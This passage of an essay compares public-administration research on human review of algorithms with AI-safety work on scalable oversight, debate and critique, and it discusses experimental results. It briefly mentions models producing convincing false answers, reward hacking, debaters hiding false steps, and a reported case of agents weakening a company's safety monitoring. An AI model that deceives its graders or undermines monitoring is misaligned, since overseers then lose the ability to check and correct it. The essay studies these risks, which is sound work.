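The EU's AI Act deals with some of these conditions. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover knowledge and authority reasonably well, but requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment followed discriminatory advice after a warning. A limit on how many cases a reviewer handles each day might help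 more.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. AI safety researchers expect the problem to get worse as models improve. Developers often train a model by having people grade its answers and rewarding it for high grades. If the graders can't tell whether a convincing proof is correct, the model learns to write convincing proofs whether or not they are correct.

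Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI on work they can't easily check themselves. Most of the methods use another AI to help. The simplest is to let the machine decide when it is confident and refer the remaining cases to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6 per cent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people beat it by 71.3 per cent to 60.5. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy by:

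(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That brought the total to 89.3 per cent, and it rose to 91.3 per cent when raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations. When the AI also displayed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, raters relied on it too much. Even the search results stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

The gains have been harder to reproduce in other kinds of oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78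 per cent.

In one condition, the model showed raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On items where the model's own answer was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent to 20.6. On the others it rose by 7.3 points. The overall change was:

0.347 × (20.6 − 36.7) + 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ −0.8 percentage points

A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no difference, even though the raters had lost nearly half of their ability to correct the model. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the assistance caused the loss. Their automatic methods for choosing between the human and AI answers did no better on average than using the more accurate source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had already reported a gain of only 0.4 points from combining the two.

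### Critique and debate

People tend to agree with an answer they are shown, so another approach is to have an AI look for faults in it. Finding a bug in a long program may take a person all day, but if a critic supplies an input that makes the program fail, she can check it in a minute. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems defend opposite answers and reply to each other's arguments, after which a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. In training, the winner would receive the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A false answer should depend on a false step, and the opponent has a reason to point it out. Debate fails if a debater can hide the false step in an argument too complicated for anyone to untangle.

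Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by lowering the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added little. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Those judges also checked less once they had a critique and treated its objection as testimony, which suggests that AI models, like people, can defer to a confident machine.

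The largest recent test of debate used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent to 48.8 per cent.

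This is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is only slightly better than chance. The percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, so the final score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, a range that includes 50 per cent. The debate group also started below half, so it would probably have improved somewhat even if some members had switched answers at random. The best result came from combining several judges' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 per cent to 65.3.

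Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The accuracy of AI judges matters because a developer needs far more verdicts than people can supply and will want AI to give most of them.

Few experiments have trained models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critique reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. It contrasts this result with another study in which accuracy improved but reward hacking got worse.

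### How the two literatures differ

Public administration scholars usually have in mind a decision about one person, who suffers if it is wrong. In scalable oversight, the judge often grades answers that will shape a model's training, so a wrong verdict can affect every later user. Elasky and colleagues therefore worry most about judges who approve wrong answers, since rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward from the model. A welfare official can't treat wrongful rejections as less serious in this way, because overruling a correct award leaves somebody without money.

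The two groups also judge success differently. AI safety experiments count how often the judge reaches a known answer, so researchers choose questions that have one. Nobody can know in advance whether a child will be safe at home next year, and a parent who loses custody is entitled to reasons as well as accuracy. But many oversight laws set no test of success, and none of the policies Green examined defines "meaningful" oversight precisely. An agency could borrow from the safety researchers by adding cases with known mistakes to its reviewers' work, then counting how many mistakes they catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change. Green wants evidence of this kind before an agency adopts an algorithm.

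Safety researchers pay close attention to a judge's limitations, including prior beliefs that a clever debater might exploit, but they seldom ask whose interests the judge serves. The raters in these experiments were mostly online workers with no stake in the result, whereas a reviewer inside an AI company works for a business that wants to release its model. The interviews with bankers and personnel staff suggest that this difference matters. But safety researchers, unlike scholars of risk scores, have to consider whether the machine might work against its overseer. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

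Refusing to use a system is central to Green's proposal. Most research on scalable oversight is about how to supervise a stronger model, on the assumption that somebody will build it. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. A failed check would rule out relying on debate, but not necessarily using the model. People who fear catastrophe do call for refusal elsewhere, as when Amodei asks for the government to have the power to block models. Still, a company could present its oversight research as a reason to release a model, and a weak method would then give the same false reassurance that Green found in government. A demanding standard for the method would reduce that danger if failing it affected the release.

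### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, see accountability and scalable oversight as related attempts to supervise complex systems reliably. They blame social and institutional barriers for separating safety and ethics researchers. They measured co-authorship rather than citations, using papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed 102,329 papers to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check with a language model. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1 per cent joined authors in the same field.

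Roytburg and Miller's separate figures were 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The combined figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the separate figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. This arithmetic works if there are only two camps, but 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the headline figure depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller treated them.

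Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less striking when compared with chance. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random. A safety author could reach an ethics author within five steps in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. The fields are separate, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is a strong description of that gap. Their sample of conferences also leaves out law journals, where both Green's article and *Humans in the Loop* appeared, so the study covers computer scientists who work on fairness better than it covers scholars of public administration.

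Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the subjects that safety researchers study. They searched two scholarly databases, followed references from 11 influential papers and kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and only some papers discussed existential risk directly. This counts against the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction, though the search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded each paper's citation count, but not whether the citations came from safety or ethics.

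Neither study can therefore show how often the two fields cite each other, and a citation count would be an imperfect measure of influence. A researcher may cite Green out of habit or to disagree with him. Another may design a better experiment after hearing his argument from a colleague and never cite him. Counting co-authored papers would miss researchers who read another field's work without joining its projects.

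The reference lists of individual papers show a connection that neither study measured. Green draws on research in human-computer interaction, as do Jain and colleagues, including some of the same experiments. Both papers cite work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people defer less to a machine if they have to make their own decision before seeing its advice. A welfare office or an AI company could require this of its reviewers, although each review would take longer.
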